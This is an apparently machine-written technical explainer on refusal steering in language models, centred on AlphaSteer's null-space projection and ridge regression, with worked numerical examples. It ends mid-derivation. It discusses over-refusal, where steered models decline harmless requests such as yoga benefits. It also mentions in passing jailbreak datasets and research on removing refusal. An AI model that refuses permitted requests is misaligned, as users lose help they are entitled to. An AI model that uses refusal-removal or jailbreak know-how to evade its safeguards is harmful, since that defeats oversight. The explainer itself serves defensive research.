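# Using linear regression to build refusal steering vectors from harmful-prompt activations

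## Activations, refusal and the mean-difference direction

Refusal steering is a technique for making a language model decline harmful requests by changing its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, without changing its weights. In its simplest form, the technique adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. Researchers usually obtain this vector by subtracting one average activation from another. Linear regression, fitted to the activations by least squares, can set how much steering each prompt receives or supply the steering vector itself. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) used such a fit to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

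### Activations and what steering does to them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes one vector for each token position, called the activation and written h. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that many steering experiments use, has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

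Each layer adds two contributions to the activation it receives, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network. Because layers add to the activation rather than overwrite it, a vector inserted at layer 15 persists through later layers unless they cancel it, and everything computed afterwards depends on it. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a probability for every possible next token. Inserting a vector at a middle layer can therefore change the start of a reply from "Sure" to "I can't".

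The token position matters as well as the layer. Chat models wrap the user's request in a template, so the last token of the prompt is normally part of that template. By this position, the model has processed the whole request and is about to produce the first token of its reply. Sheng and colleagues take their steering vectors from this position, as do Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*.

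Additive steering replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + λr

where r is the steering vector and λ, the steering strength, is an ordinary number. Some implementations do this at one layer and others at several, and most do it at every token position. Both the layer and the strength need tuning. Marshall and colleagues found that a badly chosen layer gave either no effect or nonsense, and that the useful layers lay near the middle of the network. Too large a λ disrupts the coherence of the text and too small a λ does nothing, as Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, note.

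Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because the size of the change to the activations also depends on the length of r. Sheng and colleagues leave r at its natural length and use λ between 0.14 and 0.5. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) rescale r to length one and need a λ of 2.5 on Llama 3 8B and 100 on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

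### The mean-difference direction

The usual recipe for r takes two groups of prompts, runs the model on both, and records h at the same layer and token position each time. The mean-difference direction is

r = (1/n₁) Σ h(p) − (1/n₂) Σ h(q)

where p runs over the n₁ prompts of the first group and q over the n₂ prompts of the second. Adding r moves an activation by exactly the distance between the two averages. Whether that is enough to change the behaviour depends on how the groups are spread around their averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets of model behaviours and found that steering worked better where the two groups were well separated along the line joining their means. With separate clusters, one constant shift carries most of the second group across the boundary. With overlapping clusters, any single shift is wrong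 for many prompts.

The formula does not mention refusal. It returns whatever differs on average between the two groups. A simple model of an activation makes this concrete. Suppose that

h = h₀ + a·u + b·t + noise

where u is a direction that controls refusal, t is a direction that encodes something else, such as the topic of the request, and a and b measure how much of each the prompt contains. The noise averages out over many prompts, and the difference of means becomes

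r = (difference in average a)·u + (difference in average b)·t.

The second term vanishes only when the groups match on b, so what r contains depends on the choice of groups. The literature uses the name "refusal direction" for directions computed from two different choices of groups.

### Harmful against harmless prompts

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made the best-known version of the first contrast. They subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. The harmful instructions came from four safety-testing datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They computed a candidate vector for each layer and each template token after the request, then kept the one that performed best on held-out prompts. Adding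 it to the activations of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, made them refuse harmless requests too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. The paper also studies how to remove refusal.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) still use this method in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, and they add some evidence that the resulting direction is related to refusal. They took steering vectors for unrelated traits, such as openness, and measured how each one changed the success of a simple jailbreak. In five of six models, the vector's alignment with the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in that change, but there was no such relation in the smallest model.

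Harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than how the model responds to them. They also differ in whether the content is dangerous, in subject matter and, when they come from separate datasets, probably in phrasing and length. Of these differences, harmfulness has been studied most thoroughly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, then examined how the activations of the four groups cluster. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay close to other harmful prompts at the last token of the user's instruction, but close to other answered prompts at the last token of the full prompt, after the template.

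In a second experiment, the same team asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Yet steering along either direction could make the model refuse harmless instructions. A rise in refusals is therefore poor evidence that r encodes only refusal, and two researchers who use the same groups of prompts but take activations a few tokens apart may get mean-difference vectors that encode different things.

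The direction also depends on which kinds of harmful prompt are in the first group. Joad and colleagues built one direction for each of 11 categories of request that a model should decline or cannot properly answer, from hate speech to incomplete questions. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular.

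### Refused against answered prompts, all of them harmful

The second contrast uses only harmful prompts, and r is the average activation on those the model refused minus the average on those it answered. To compute r this way for AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues ran each model on 720 harmful prompts from four datasets, classified the responses, and randomly discarded refused prompts until the two groups were the same size. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) build the refusal vector in *ALTSTEER* from the same contrast, on the grounds that features of harmful content largely cancel when both groups contain harmful prompts.

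*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) computes two vectors. The rejection direction is the mean activation for harmful prompts the model refused minus the mean for harmful prompts it answered. The harmfulness direction compares harmless with harmful prompts, using only prompts the model answered, so the content varies while the behaviour stays constant. The method needs both because harmless prompts can fall on the "answered" side of the rejection direction, where jailbreaks also lie, which is unsurprising since no harmless prompts were used to compute that direction.

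Even when every prompt is harmful, the refused and complied groups can differ in topic, because models refuse some kinds of harmful request far more reliably than others. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measured non-compliance across several models and found 95 per cent for violent crimes but 47 per cent for specialised advice. In a hypothetical set with 100 prompts of each kind, those rates would put 95 violent-crime prompts and 47 advice prompts in the refused group, and 5 and 53 in the complied group. Violent crime would make up two thirds of the refused group but less than a tenth of the complied group, so the difference of means would include a large component for violent crime versus advice. Subsampling the refused group at random, as AlphaSteer does, equalises the group sizes but doesn't correct this imbalance in topic.

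*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a logic task, where a model must judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model's errors fell mostly in one of these two classes, so the vector meant to separate right from wrong answers largely separated the two classes instead. One remedy the paper lists, balancing successes and failures within each class before subtracting the means, would also apply to refusal.

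*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested the effect of topic imbalance on ten concepts unrelated to refusal, using training sets in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one cluster of topics. Grand-mean centring, a variant of mean-difference steering, then produced a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which suggests that topic caused the drop. The skew was deliberately severe, so the 46 per cent loss is not an estimate of the loss for refusal vectors.

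A well-trained model answers few plainly harmful prompts, so the average for the answered group may also be imprecise. The error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts. Harmful-versus-harmless vectors avoid this problem because both kinds of prompt are plentiful.

### Why a fixed vector causes over-refusal

Even with a cleaner r, steering would still have the problem that the term λr in its formula does not depend on the prompt. Marshall and colleagues measure an activation's position along r as (h·r)/‖r‖². Steering raises this number by λ for every prompt, however much refusal is already present. The activations for a bomb recipe request and a bread recipe request therefore move by the same amount in the same direction.

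The result is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a small Qwen chat model with a refusal vector added declined to name two countries that use the euro. When Joad and colleagues steered along each of their 11 directions, refusals of harmful and harmless test prompts rose together every time, despite the differences between the vectors. *PatchBench* (2026), which includes unconditional refusal steering as a control, likewise reports high refusal on harmful prompts and noticeably worse performance on harmless ones. The fixed r in the AlphaSteer experiments also causes over-refusal, although it, unlike the vectors above, comes from the refused-against-answered contrast.

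Lowering λ does not solve the problem, because different types of jailbreak, such as role-play instructions, encoded text and strings found by an optimisation program, need different amounts of steering. In the *AdaSteer* experiments, each type had its own typical position along the rejection direction. The λ needed to produce a refusal rose almost linearly as inputs lay further towards the side of prompts the model answers. A λ large enough to stop the most distant jailbreaks shifts every harmless prompt by the same amount.

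One response, used by Lee and colleagues, is to add the refusal vector only when a prompt's activation is similar enough to those of a chosen category of prompts to pass a threshold. The threshold must also work for prompts unlike those used to set it. When Kwon and colleagues tested this method on Llama 3.1, it selected many ordinary mathematics questions for steering. The method also adds either the full vector or none of it, whereas a regression can vary the amount of steering continuously with the activation.

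### Least squares and the ridge penalty

Take a case with a single predictor. Let x be one number computed from a prompt's activation and y a refusal score between 0 and 10. Three prompts have x = 1, 2, 3 and y = 1, 3, 7. Least squares looks for the coefficient w that brings wx as close as possible to y, in the sense of minimising the sum of squared errors Σ(y − wx)². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

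w = Σxy / Σx² = (1 + 6 + 21) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 28/14 = 2.

The predictions are 2, 4 and 6. Each misses by one, so the squared errors sum to 3.

Ridge regression adds a charge for large coefficients. It minimises Σ(y − wx)² + αw², where α is the ridge penalty, and the solution becomes

w = Σxy / (Σx² + α).

The closed-form matrix solution in *AlphaSteer* reduces to this expression when there is one predictor. With α = 2, the coefficient drops to 28/16 = 1.75. The sum of squared errors rises to 3.875, but the total including the penalty falls from 11 to 10.

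So far the penalty has only made the fit slightly worse, but it helps when a predictor barely varies. If the same three prompts have x = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, ordinary least squares returns w = 200, and a new prompt with x = 0.1 would score 20 on a scale that ends at 10. With α = 2, the coefficient falls to about 0.14 and the new prompt scores close to zero. The same penalty reduced the earlier coefficient by only an eighth. Ridge shrinks coefficients most in directions where the training data hardly vary, because a large coefficient there most likely reflects noise.

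Activations have many such directions. Also, with 4,096 coordinates and fewer than 4,096 prompts, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data equally well, and any positive α makes the solution unique. A very large α shrinks all the coefficients towards zero, including the useful ones.

The refusal target, which is the quantity the regression predicts, determines what the regression produces for steering. When the target is a vector, the regression is fitted to map each harmful prompt's activation to r, so the mean difference is still needed to provide r. Each coordinate of r needs its own set of coefficients, which together form a matrix. Multiplying that matrix by a new prompt's activation gives the vector to add, which can be long for one prompt and almost zero for another.

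When the target is a score, the regression predicts one number per prompt, and its weight vector has one coefficient for each coordinate of the activation h. This vector points in the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest, and it can replace r in the steering formula. It doesn't require a mean difference, but it is still one fixed vector for all prompts, and adding it to every prompt's activations can cause the same over-refusal.

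## Fitting a matrix that maps harmful activations to the refusal vector

AlphaSteer keeps the refusal vector r but makes the amount of steering depend on the prompt. Where additive steering computes h + λr for every prompt, AlphaSteer computes

h′ = h + λΔPh

Sheng and colleagues construct the null-space projection P, a matrix that deletes from an activation the directions in which benign activations mainly vary, so that little of a benign activation remains. They then fit Δ, a matrix of regression coefficients, to map what remains of a harmful activation close to r. Each steered layer has its own r, P and Δ, and the steps below apply to one layer at a time.

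### The three sets of prompts

The method needs activations from three sets of prompts, two of which overlap.

| Purpose | Prompts | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Computing r | 720 harmful | 420 from AdvBench and 100 each from MaliciousInstruct, TDC23-RedTeaming and JailbreakBench |
| Computing P | 14,000 benign | 10,000 from Alpaca and 4,000 from CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should not comply |
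| Fitting Δ | 2,000 harmful | the same 720, plus 280 from WildGuardMix and 1,000 from JailbreakV-28K |

The 720 prompts in the first row give r through the refused-against-answered contrast described earlier.

The regression uses r as the target for all 2,000 harmful prompts, whether or not the model already refuses them without steering. Half of the prompts come from JailbreakV-28K, a collection of jailbreaks, so the data includes disguised requests as well as plain ones. To keep test material out of the fit, Sheng and colleagues removed prompts that matched the test prompts in wording or meaning, along with jailbreaks similar to those in the test set.

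### Deleting the benign directions

Let B be the matrix whose columns are the 14,000 benign activations. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, B has 4,096 rows. The aim is to find directions along which benign activations have no component, because a matrix fitted using only those directions maps benign activations to zero.

For any direction v of length one, the squared components of the benign activations along v add up to

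Σ(v·h)² = vᵀBBᵀv

where ᵀ marks the transpose. The matrix BBᵀ is the uncentred covariance of the benign activations: a covariance matrix, up to a constant factor, in which nobody has subtracted the mean first. Its eigenvectors are 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each one equals the sum above for that direction. If an eigenvalue is zero, every benign activation in the sample has a component of exactly zero there. The directions with zero eigenvalues make up the null space.

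BBᵀ can replace B because the two matrices have the same null space, since a sum of squares is zero only when each term is zero. BBᵀ also stays at 4,096 by 4,096 however many benign prompts are used, so decomposing it takes little compute.

Leaving the mean in is important because a centred covariance measures only the spread of the benign activations around their mean. The sum of squares along v also includes the squared component of the mean along v, counted once per prompt. If all benign activations share the same large component along a direction, a centred covariance could give that direction a tiny eigenvalue. The component would then survive the projection, and Δ could turn it into steering for every benign prompt.

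Sheng and colleagues sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, keep the 60 per cent with the smallest eigenvalues, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix U. The projection is

P = UUᵀ

Multiplying an activation by P keeps its components along the chosen directions and deletes the rest. With 4,096 dimensions, about 2,460 directions remain.

If all the kept eigenvalues were exactly zero, then PB = 0, so ΔPB = 0 for any matrix Δ. The regression could then take any coefficients without changing any benign activation in the sample. The proof in the AlphaSteer paper covers this case.

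The directions kept by the 60 per cent rule need not have eigenvalues of zero, because there are 14,000 prompts in only 4,096 dimensions. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *AlphaEdit*, the model-editing paper from which AlphaSteer takes its projection, that eigenvalues are rarely zero in practice. They keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most 0.01. This threshold limits how much benign activation can lie along each kept direction, but the number of kept directions varies with the data. AlphaSteer's rule instead fixes the number of directions and sets no limit on their eigenvalues.

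The size of the remainder is easy to compute. Summed over the benign sample, the squared length of Ph equals the sum of the kept eigenvalues. The steering that any one benign prompt receives then satisfies

length of λΔPh ≤ λ × s × (length of Ph)

where s is the largest factor by which ΔP stretches any vector. Benign prompts therefore stay almost unsteered when the kept eigenvalues are small and the regression coefficients are moderate. The projection is responsible for the first condition and the ridge penalty helps with the second. Sheng and colleagues accordingly describe the benign output as nearly zero in their abstract, although the proof gives exactly zero. For a benign prompt outside the sample, even a true null space would guarantee nothing, since the new activation may have a component along a direction that all 14,000 others lacked.

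### The regression objective

Let H be the matrix whose columns are the 2,000 harmful activations, and let R be a matrix of the same shape in which every column is a copy of r. The regression chooses Δ to minimise

‖ΔPH − R‖² + α‖ΔP‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares of all entries. Each column of ΔPH is the vector that the method would add for one harmful prompt, before multiplication by λ. The first term is the total squared distance between these vectors and r. The second is the ridge penalty, which falls on ΔP because Δ affects the activations only through that product.

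AlphaSteer prints both norms in this objective without squares, but its derivation replaces each norm with the trace of a matrix times its own transpose. That trace is the sum of squared entries, so the published solution minimises the squared version. Fang and colleagues print the squares in the objective they use for editing. In a reimplementation, minimising the unsquared version would also give a ridge solution, but its effective penalty would be α multiplied by ‖ΔPH − R‖/‖ΔP‖, so the same α = 10 would shrink the coefficients by a different amount.

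The method also depends on the regression having no constant term. All the targets are identical, so a regression with a constant could fit them perfectly by setting every coefficient to zero and the constant to r. This would be the same as fixed-vector steering and cause the same over-refusal. Without a constant, the output depends only on the activation, and an activation that P maps to zero produces no steering.

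A case with two-number activations shows the pieces together. Suppose the benign activations are (3, 0) and (5, 0). They have no component along the second coordinate, so P deletes the first coordinate and keeps the second. Suppose the harmful activations are (4, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 3). After projection, only the values 1, 2 and 3 remain as predictors. Let r = (−5, 10) and α = 1. The one-predictor ridge formula, w = Σxy / (Σx² + α), applies to each coordinate of r separately:

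- first coordinate: −5 × 6 / (14 + 1) = −2
- second coordinate: 10 × 6 / (14 + 1) = 4

The fitted matrix maps the activations of the three harmful prompts to (−2, 4), (−4, 8) and (−6, 12), while the target for each is (−5, 10). All three outputs are multiples of r, as they always are when the targets are identical. The matrix maps a benign activation at (4, 0) to zero, and one at (4, 0.1), slightly outside the benign pattern, to (−0.2, 0.4).

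The steering changes the first coordinate even though P deleted it, because P removes that coordinate only from the regression's input and does not restrict the output. The added vector can therefore point along directions in which benign activations vary widely, as long as the input that triggers it lies outside those directions.

### The closed form

Because the objective is quadratic in Δ, setting its gradient to zero gives the minimum directly, without iterative training. Writing X for PH, the condition is

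2(ΔX − R)Xᵀ + 2αΔPPᵀ = 0

The first part comes from the squared error and the second from the penalty. Moving the term with R to the other side gives

Δ(XXᵀ + αPPᵀ) = RXᵀ

A projection of this kind equals its own transpose, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so PPᵀ is simply P. Substituting PH back for X, the solution is

Δ = RHᵀP(PHHᵀP + αP)⁺

The sign ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions where it can and returns zero on the others. An ordinary inverse doesn't exist here, since the matrix in brackets sends the deleted 40 per cent of directions to zero. An equivalent formula avoids the pseudoinverse by solving for the product ΔP, which is all that steering needs:

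ΔP = RHᵀP(HHᵀP + αI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Fang and colleagues write their solution in this second form.

Without the penalty (α = 0), a fit on Llama would normally reproduce all 2,000 targets exactly, including their noise, because the 2,000 harmful activations can span at most 2,000 of the roughly 2,460 kept directions.

Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient along each eigenvector of PHHᵀP by s/(s + α), where s now stands for the sum of the squared components of the projected harmful activations along that eigenvector. Sheng and colleagues generally set α to 10. If the 2,000 activations have an average squared component of 0.005 along a direction, s is 10 and the coefficient is halved. If the average is ten times larger, the coefficient keeps 91 per cent of its value. The regression therefore relies mostly on directions along which benign activations have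 very small components and harmful activations have large ones.

### The regression does not find the refusal vector

In the closed form, r appears only inside R, at the left end. The rest of the expression depends on the harmful activations, the projection and α. If r were replaced with a different vector, such as one that makes a model answer in French, the same calculation would map harmful activations to that vector with the same relative error.

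The regression therefore does not help find a direction that causes refusal. If r contains an unwanted component for topic, the fitted matrix adds that component too, in proportion. A low squared error means only that the projected harmful activations have enough in common for a linear map to send them all near one point, so it is not evidence that r is a good refusal vector. The only way to tell whether adding r at that layer makes the model refuse is to check the model's responses.

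### Settings and cost

ΔP is the same for every prompt, so a user can compute it once and store it. Steering a new prompt then takes one matrix-vector multiplication at each chosen layer, after which λΔPh is added.

Sheng and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.14 for Gemma-2-9b-IT. If the fit were perfect, λr would be added to a harmful prompt's activation, which on Llama is half the distance between the average activations of refused and answered prompts. For real harmful prompts, the shift is larger or smaller than λr, as in the two-number example.

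The team steers at middle layers, which they select by comparing the length of the steering vector, ΔPh, on benign and harmful prompts at each layer. They prefer layers where the two sets of lengths separate clearly. This is a sensible check on the projection and the regression because it shows whether the matrix responds to harmful prompts and not to benign ones, but it does not measure how r affects the model's behaviour at a given layer.

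Fitting the matrix takes far less computation than fine-tuning a model to refuse. Fine-tuning repeatedly computes gradients through the whole network, whereas AlphaSteer needs only recorded activations, one eigendecomposition and one linear solve per layer. Sheng and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single NVIDIA A40 graphics card.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a method that sets the steering strength with a classifier, and compares it with an independent implementation of AlphaSteer for reducing toxic text. This implementation follows the original except that it trains on activations averaged over the tokens of a text, which gave a more robust trade-off between toxicity and general ability. The classifier-based method still performed better, and the paper offers two explanations. The first is that AlphaSteer's behaviour depends on three interdependent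 estimates (the projection, the refusal vector and the regression), which makes it hard to interpret. The second is that the number of coefficients grows with the square of the activation's length, which makes overfitting more likely when training data are scarce.

The parts of the method do depend on each other. Changing the 60 per cent cut changes P, which changes the predictors and hence every coefficient, and any error in r passes straight into the output. On Llama, Δ has nearly 16.8 million entries per layer, but identical targets tie its rows together and leave far fewer free numbers to estimate, so the number of coefficients is less of a problem than it looks.

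### The debt to model editing

The projection is older than refusal steering. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) used it to train one network on a sequence of tasks, restricting each weight update to the null space of the earlier tasks so that learning a new task would do little damage to earlier learning. Fang and colleagues adopted the procedure in *AlphaEdit* for model editing, which changes individual facts in a language model by altering its weights. *AlphaEdit* and *AlphaSteer* share three authors.

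Model editors treat one weight matrix W in a feed-forward network as a lookup table. An input vector, the key, encodes a subject and a relation, such as "The latest Olympic Game was held in". Multiplying it by W gives an output vector, the value, which encodes the answer. To change some facts, AlphaEdit takes their keys K and the desired new values V and minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The projection comes from the uncentred covariance of keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which represent everything the model should retain. When edits are made in batches, a further term preserves earlier edits.

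AlphaEdit's objective becomes the AlphaSteer objective with α = 1 when W is the identity matrix, K is the harmful activations H, and V is H + R. AlphaSteer therefore "edits" the identity map so that it sends each harmful activation h to h + r and leaves benign activations unchanged. The two methods differ mainly in how they set targets. AlphaEdit uses gradient descent to find a separate target value for each fact that raises the probability of the new answer, so every target depends on the model's output. AlphaSteer uses one displacement for all prompts, computed from averages.

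The editing work also gives a reason to project rather than include the benign activations in the regression with a target of zero. Earlier editing methods did something similar to the latter, adding the error on preserved facts to the objective and balancing it against the error on new ones. Fang and colleagues argue that such methods give the new facts too much weight and so damage the old ones. With a true null space, the benign error is zero for every Δ, so no balancing is needed. Under the 60 per cent rule, some of the trade-off returns in the choice of how many directions to keep. Keeping more lets the regression use more of each harmful activation, but it also lets through more of each benign one.

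Results from editing suggest that the protection is partial. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and tested it on related facts that the edits should not have changed. The model preferred the correct answer on 89.5 per cent of these prompts before editing and 67.9 per cent afterwards, compared with 51.6 per cent after the same number of edits by MEMIT, an earlier method without the projection. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and obtained 69.0 per cent. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance held until 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000.

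AlphaSteer has no direct counterpart to that later deterioration, because it fits its matrix once instead of accumulating thousands of changes. The loss on related facts is more relevant. As Suresh and Hariharan point out, the projection comes from one fixed sample, and its guarantee applies only to that sample. In refusal steering, harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones are the most exposed to the same weakness.

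## What the fit learns is how much of a fixed vector to add

In the two-number example, the fitted matrix produced some multiple of r for every harmful prompt. The closed form implies that the same holds with 4,096 numbers per activation. Whatever its size, the matrix can only change how much of r is added, and the regression learns how that amount depends on the activation.

### Reducing the matrix to a gate

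Let X again stand for PH, the matrix whose columns are the projected harmful activations. In this notation, the matrix that steering uses is

ΔP = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + αI)⁻¹

Every column of R is r, so R equals r**1**ᵀ, where **1** is a column of ones with one entry per harmful prompt. Substituting this gives

ΔP = r[**1**ᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ + αI)⁻¹] = rwᵀ

where

w = (XXᵀ + αI)⁻¹X**1**

The expression in square brackets is a single row of 4,096 numbers, and w is that row written as a column. A column times a row is a full-sized matrix, but each of its columns is a multiple of r. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one. Multiplying it by an activation gives (w·h)r, so AlphaSteer's steering formula becomes

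h′ = h + λ(w·h)r

The number w·h, called the gate, sets how much of r each prompt receives, and λ scales it by the same factor for every prompt. Because w lies entirely within the directions that P keeps, the components of h that P deletes don't affect the gate.

The vector w also solves a regression of its own. It minimises

Σ(1 − w·x)² + α‖w‖²

where x runs over the projected harmful activations. Setting the gradient to zero gives (XXᵀ + αI)w = X**1**, which is the formula for w above. The fit is therefore a ridge regression of the constant 1 on the projected harmful activations, with no intercept. Without an intercept to absorb the constant target, w has to point in a direction that the harmful activations share.

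*PatchBench* comes close to this reading in its background section, which describes AlphaSteer as learning "constrained scaling factors", but its appendix states that the method has no explicit gating mechanism. Both descriptions are defensible, since AlphaSteer has no threshold or separate classifier, but the published formula does contain a gate.

A user can therefore store r and w (8,192 numbers per layer on Llama) instead of the whole matrix, and replace the matrix multiplication with one dot product and one scaled addition. Anyone who already has the matrix can recover w as (ΔP)ᵀr/‖r‖² and then compute the gate for any prompt.

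AlphaSteer chooses layers by comparing the length of ΔPh on benign and harmful prompts. That length is |w·h| times the length of r, so it doesn't depend on the sign of the gate, w·h. Gates of −0.5 and 0.5 give the same length, although steering moves the two prompts in opposite directions. Comparing the signed values of w·h would distinguish them.

### An example with three coordinates

Suppose the benign activations are (4, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 0) and the harmful ones are (5, 2, 1) and (5, 2, −1). Let r = (−3, 1, 2) and α = 2. The benign activations vary only in the first coordinate, so P keeps the other two, and the projected harmful activations are (0, 2, 1) and (0, 2, −1).

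In the two kept coordinates, XXᵀ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum of the projected activations, X**1**, is (4, 0). The coefficients are therefore 4/(8 + 2) = 0.4 on the second coordinate and 0/(2 + 2) = 0 on the third, so w = (0, 0.4, 0). The table gives the resulting gates, including those for two prompts not used in the fit.

| Prompt | Activation | Gate, α = 2 | Gate, α = 0 |
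|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, used in the fit | (5, 2, 1) and (5, 2, −1) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Benign, used in the fit | (4, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Benign, unseen | (5, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Harmful, unseen | (5, 0.5, 1) | 0.2 | 0.25 |

With λ = 0.5, steering adds 0.4r = (−1.2, 0.4, 0.8) to the activation (5, 2, 1), which becomes (3.8, 2.4, 1.8).

The unseen benign prompt receives twice as much of r as the unseen harmful one. No choice of λ can correct this, because λ multiplies both gates. The third coordinate distinguishes the two classes, since it is 1 or −1 for every harmful activation in the example and 0 for every benign one, but the linear gate cannot use this difference. The two training values cancel in the sum, and a linear gate cannot respond to a component's magnitude independently of its sign.

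Setting α to zero raises every non-zero gate by a quarter without changing their ratios. In this example the penalty has the same effect as a smaller λ, because the gate uses only one coordinate. When the gate uses more than one, α also changes their relative weights. If the harmful activations were instead (5, 2, 0.1) and (5, 1, 0.2), the fit with α = 0 would give the second coordinate a coefficient of 0.33 and the third a coefficient of 3.33, making the gate exactly 1 on both prompts. A benign prompt at (5, 0, 0.5) would then receive 1.67r, more than either harmful prompt. With α = 2, the coefficients would be 0.42 and 0.06. The benign prompt would receive only 0.03r, but the two harmful prompts would receive 0.86r and 0.44r instead of r.

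### What the gate measures

The formula for w can be rewritten to separate the average of the projected harmful activations from their spread. Let x̄ be their average, n their number, and C the sum of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over all of them. Then XXᵀ = C + nx̄x̄ᵀ, and a standard identity for inverting such a sum gives

w = n(C + αI)⁻¹x̄ / (1 + m), where m = n x̄ᵀ(C + αI)⁻¹x̄

The direction of w is the average x̄, adjusted so that directions with a large spread count for less. The gate is therefore large for activations that strongly express the features the harmful training prompts consistently had after projection. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical way of separating two groups, makes a similar adjustment for spread.

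On the average harmful training prompt, the gate equals m/(1 + m), which is always below 1. In the three-coordinate example, m is 4, which gives the 0.8 in the table. The gate can exceed 1 on a single prompt, and it was 1.2 on the third harmful prompt in the earlier two-number example. The formula sets no limit on the gate, which doubles when the activation doubles. The gate can also be negative. In the three-coordinate example, an activation at (5, −1, 0) gets a gate of −0.4, so steering moves it away from refusal. Setting negative gates to zero would prevent this, but the steering formula would no longer be linear.

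A more serious limitation is that every harmful prompt has the same target, so the fit can't learn how much steering each one needs. The gates of harmful prompts differ only because the fit misses its target of 1, and the objective doesn't make a gate larger when the model is closer to answering. A jailbreak that hides its purpose well may resemble the training prompts less and so get a small gate, even though it needs more steering than a plain request.

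Steering at several layers complicates the gate further, because each layer has its own r and w, and later layers receive activations that earlier steering has changed. If the next layer passed on the added vector unchanged, its gate would shift by λ(w·h) times the dot product of its own w with the earlier r. Steering therefore builds up across layers if this dot product is positive and weakens if it is negative. In the three-coordinate example, using the same r and w at two successive layers with λ = 0.5 raises the second gate for a harmful training prompt from 0.8 to 0.96. A benign prompt with a gate of exactly zero at every layer is unaffected, because steering adds nothing to its activations.

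### Whether the fit has too many parameters

The rank-one result bears on the overfitting objection in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, by researchers at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. The paper counts on the order of D² parameters for AlphaSteer and D for its own method, where D is the length of an activation.

The vector r is calculated separately, so the regression fits only w, which has D entries rather than D². On Llama, only about 2,460 of w's 4,096 dimensions are free, because w must lie within the directions that P keeps. The number of prompts sets another limit, because w is always a weighted sum of the projected harmful activations. With 32 harmful prompts, there are at most 32 weights to fit, however long the activations are. The ridge penalty further reduces the effective number.

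The order-D² count in the objection does apply to the method's projection, P, but not to the regression coefficients. Choosing a subspace of k dimensions out of D takes k(D − k) numbers. Under AlphaSteer's 60 per cent rule, that is 0.24D², or about four million on Llama. However, the benign prompts used to compute P are easy to collect, and the calculation needs no refusal labels.

With very few benign prompts, the projection would fail to remove the parts of new benign activations that the sample didn't cover. The toxicity experiments in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* use 32 sentences per training set. If P came from 32 benign activations of length 4,096, at least 4,064 directions would have an eigenvalue of zero. The 60 per cent rule would keep 2,458 of them, and there would be no basis in the data for choosing among them. On average, the part of a new benign activation outside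 the 32 sampled directions would keep about 60 per cent of its squared length, and the regression could turn it into steering.

Overfitting also doesn't require D² parameters. The same paper notes that its own classifier, a linear rule with one coefficient per dimension, can separate a few dozen training examples perfectly even when the separation comes from noise. To prevent this, the classifier uses only the top five principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. AlphaSteer relies on the ridge penalty instead, and its eigenvalue cutoff does the opposite of principal component analysis by discarding the directions in which benign activations have the largest components. The objection is therefore right that small samples carry a risk of overfitting, but the size of Δ doesn't cause it.

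### Giving each prompt its own target

The reduction to a single gate depends on identical targets. Suppose that harmful prompt i has its own target vector rᵢ. The same closed form then gives

ΔPh = Σ(gᵢ·h)rᵢ, where gᵢ = (XXᵀ + αI)⁻¹xᵢ

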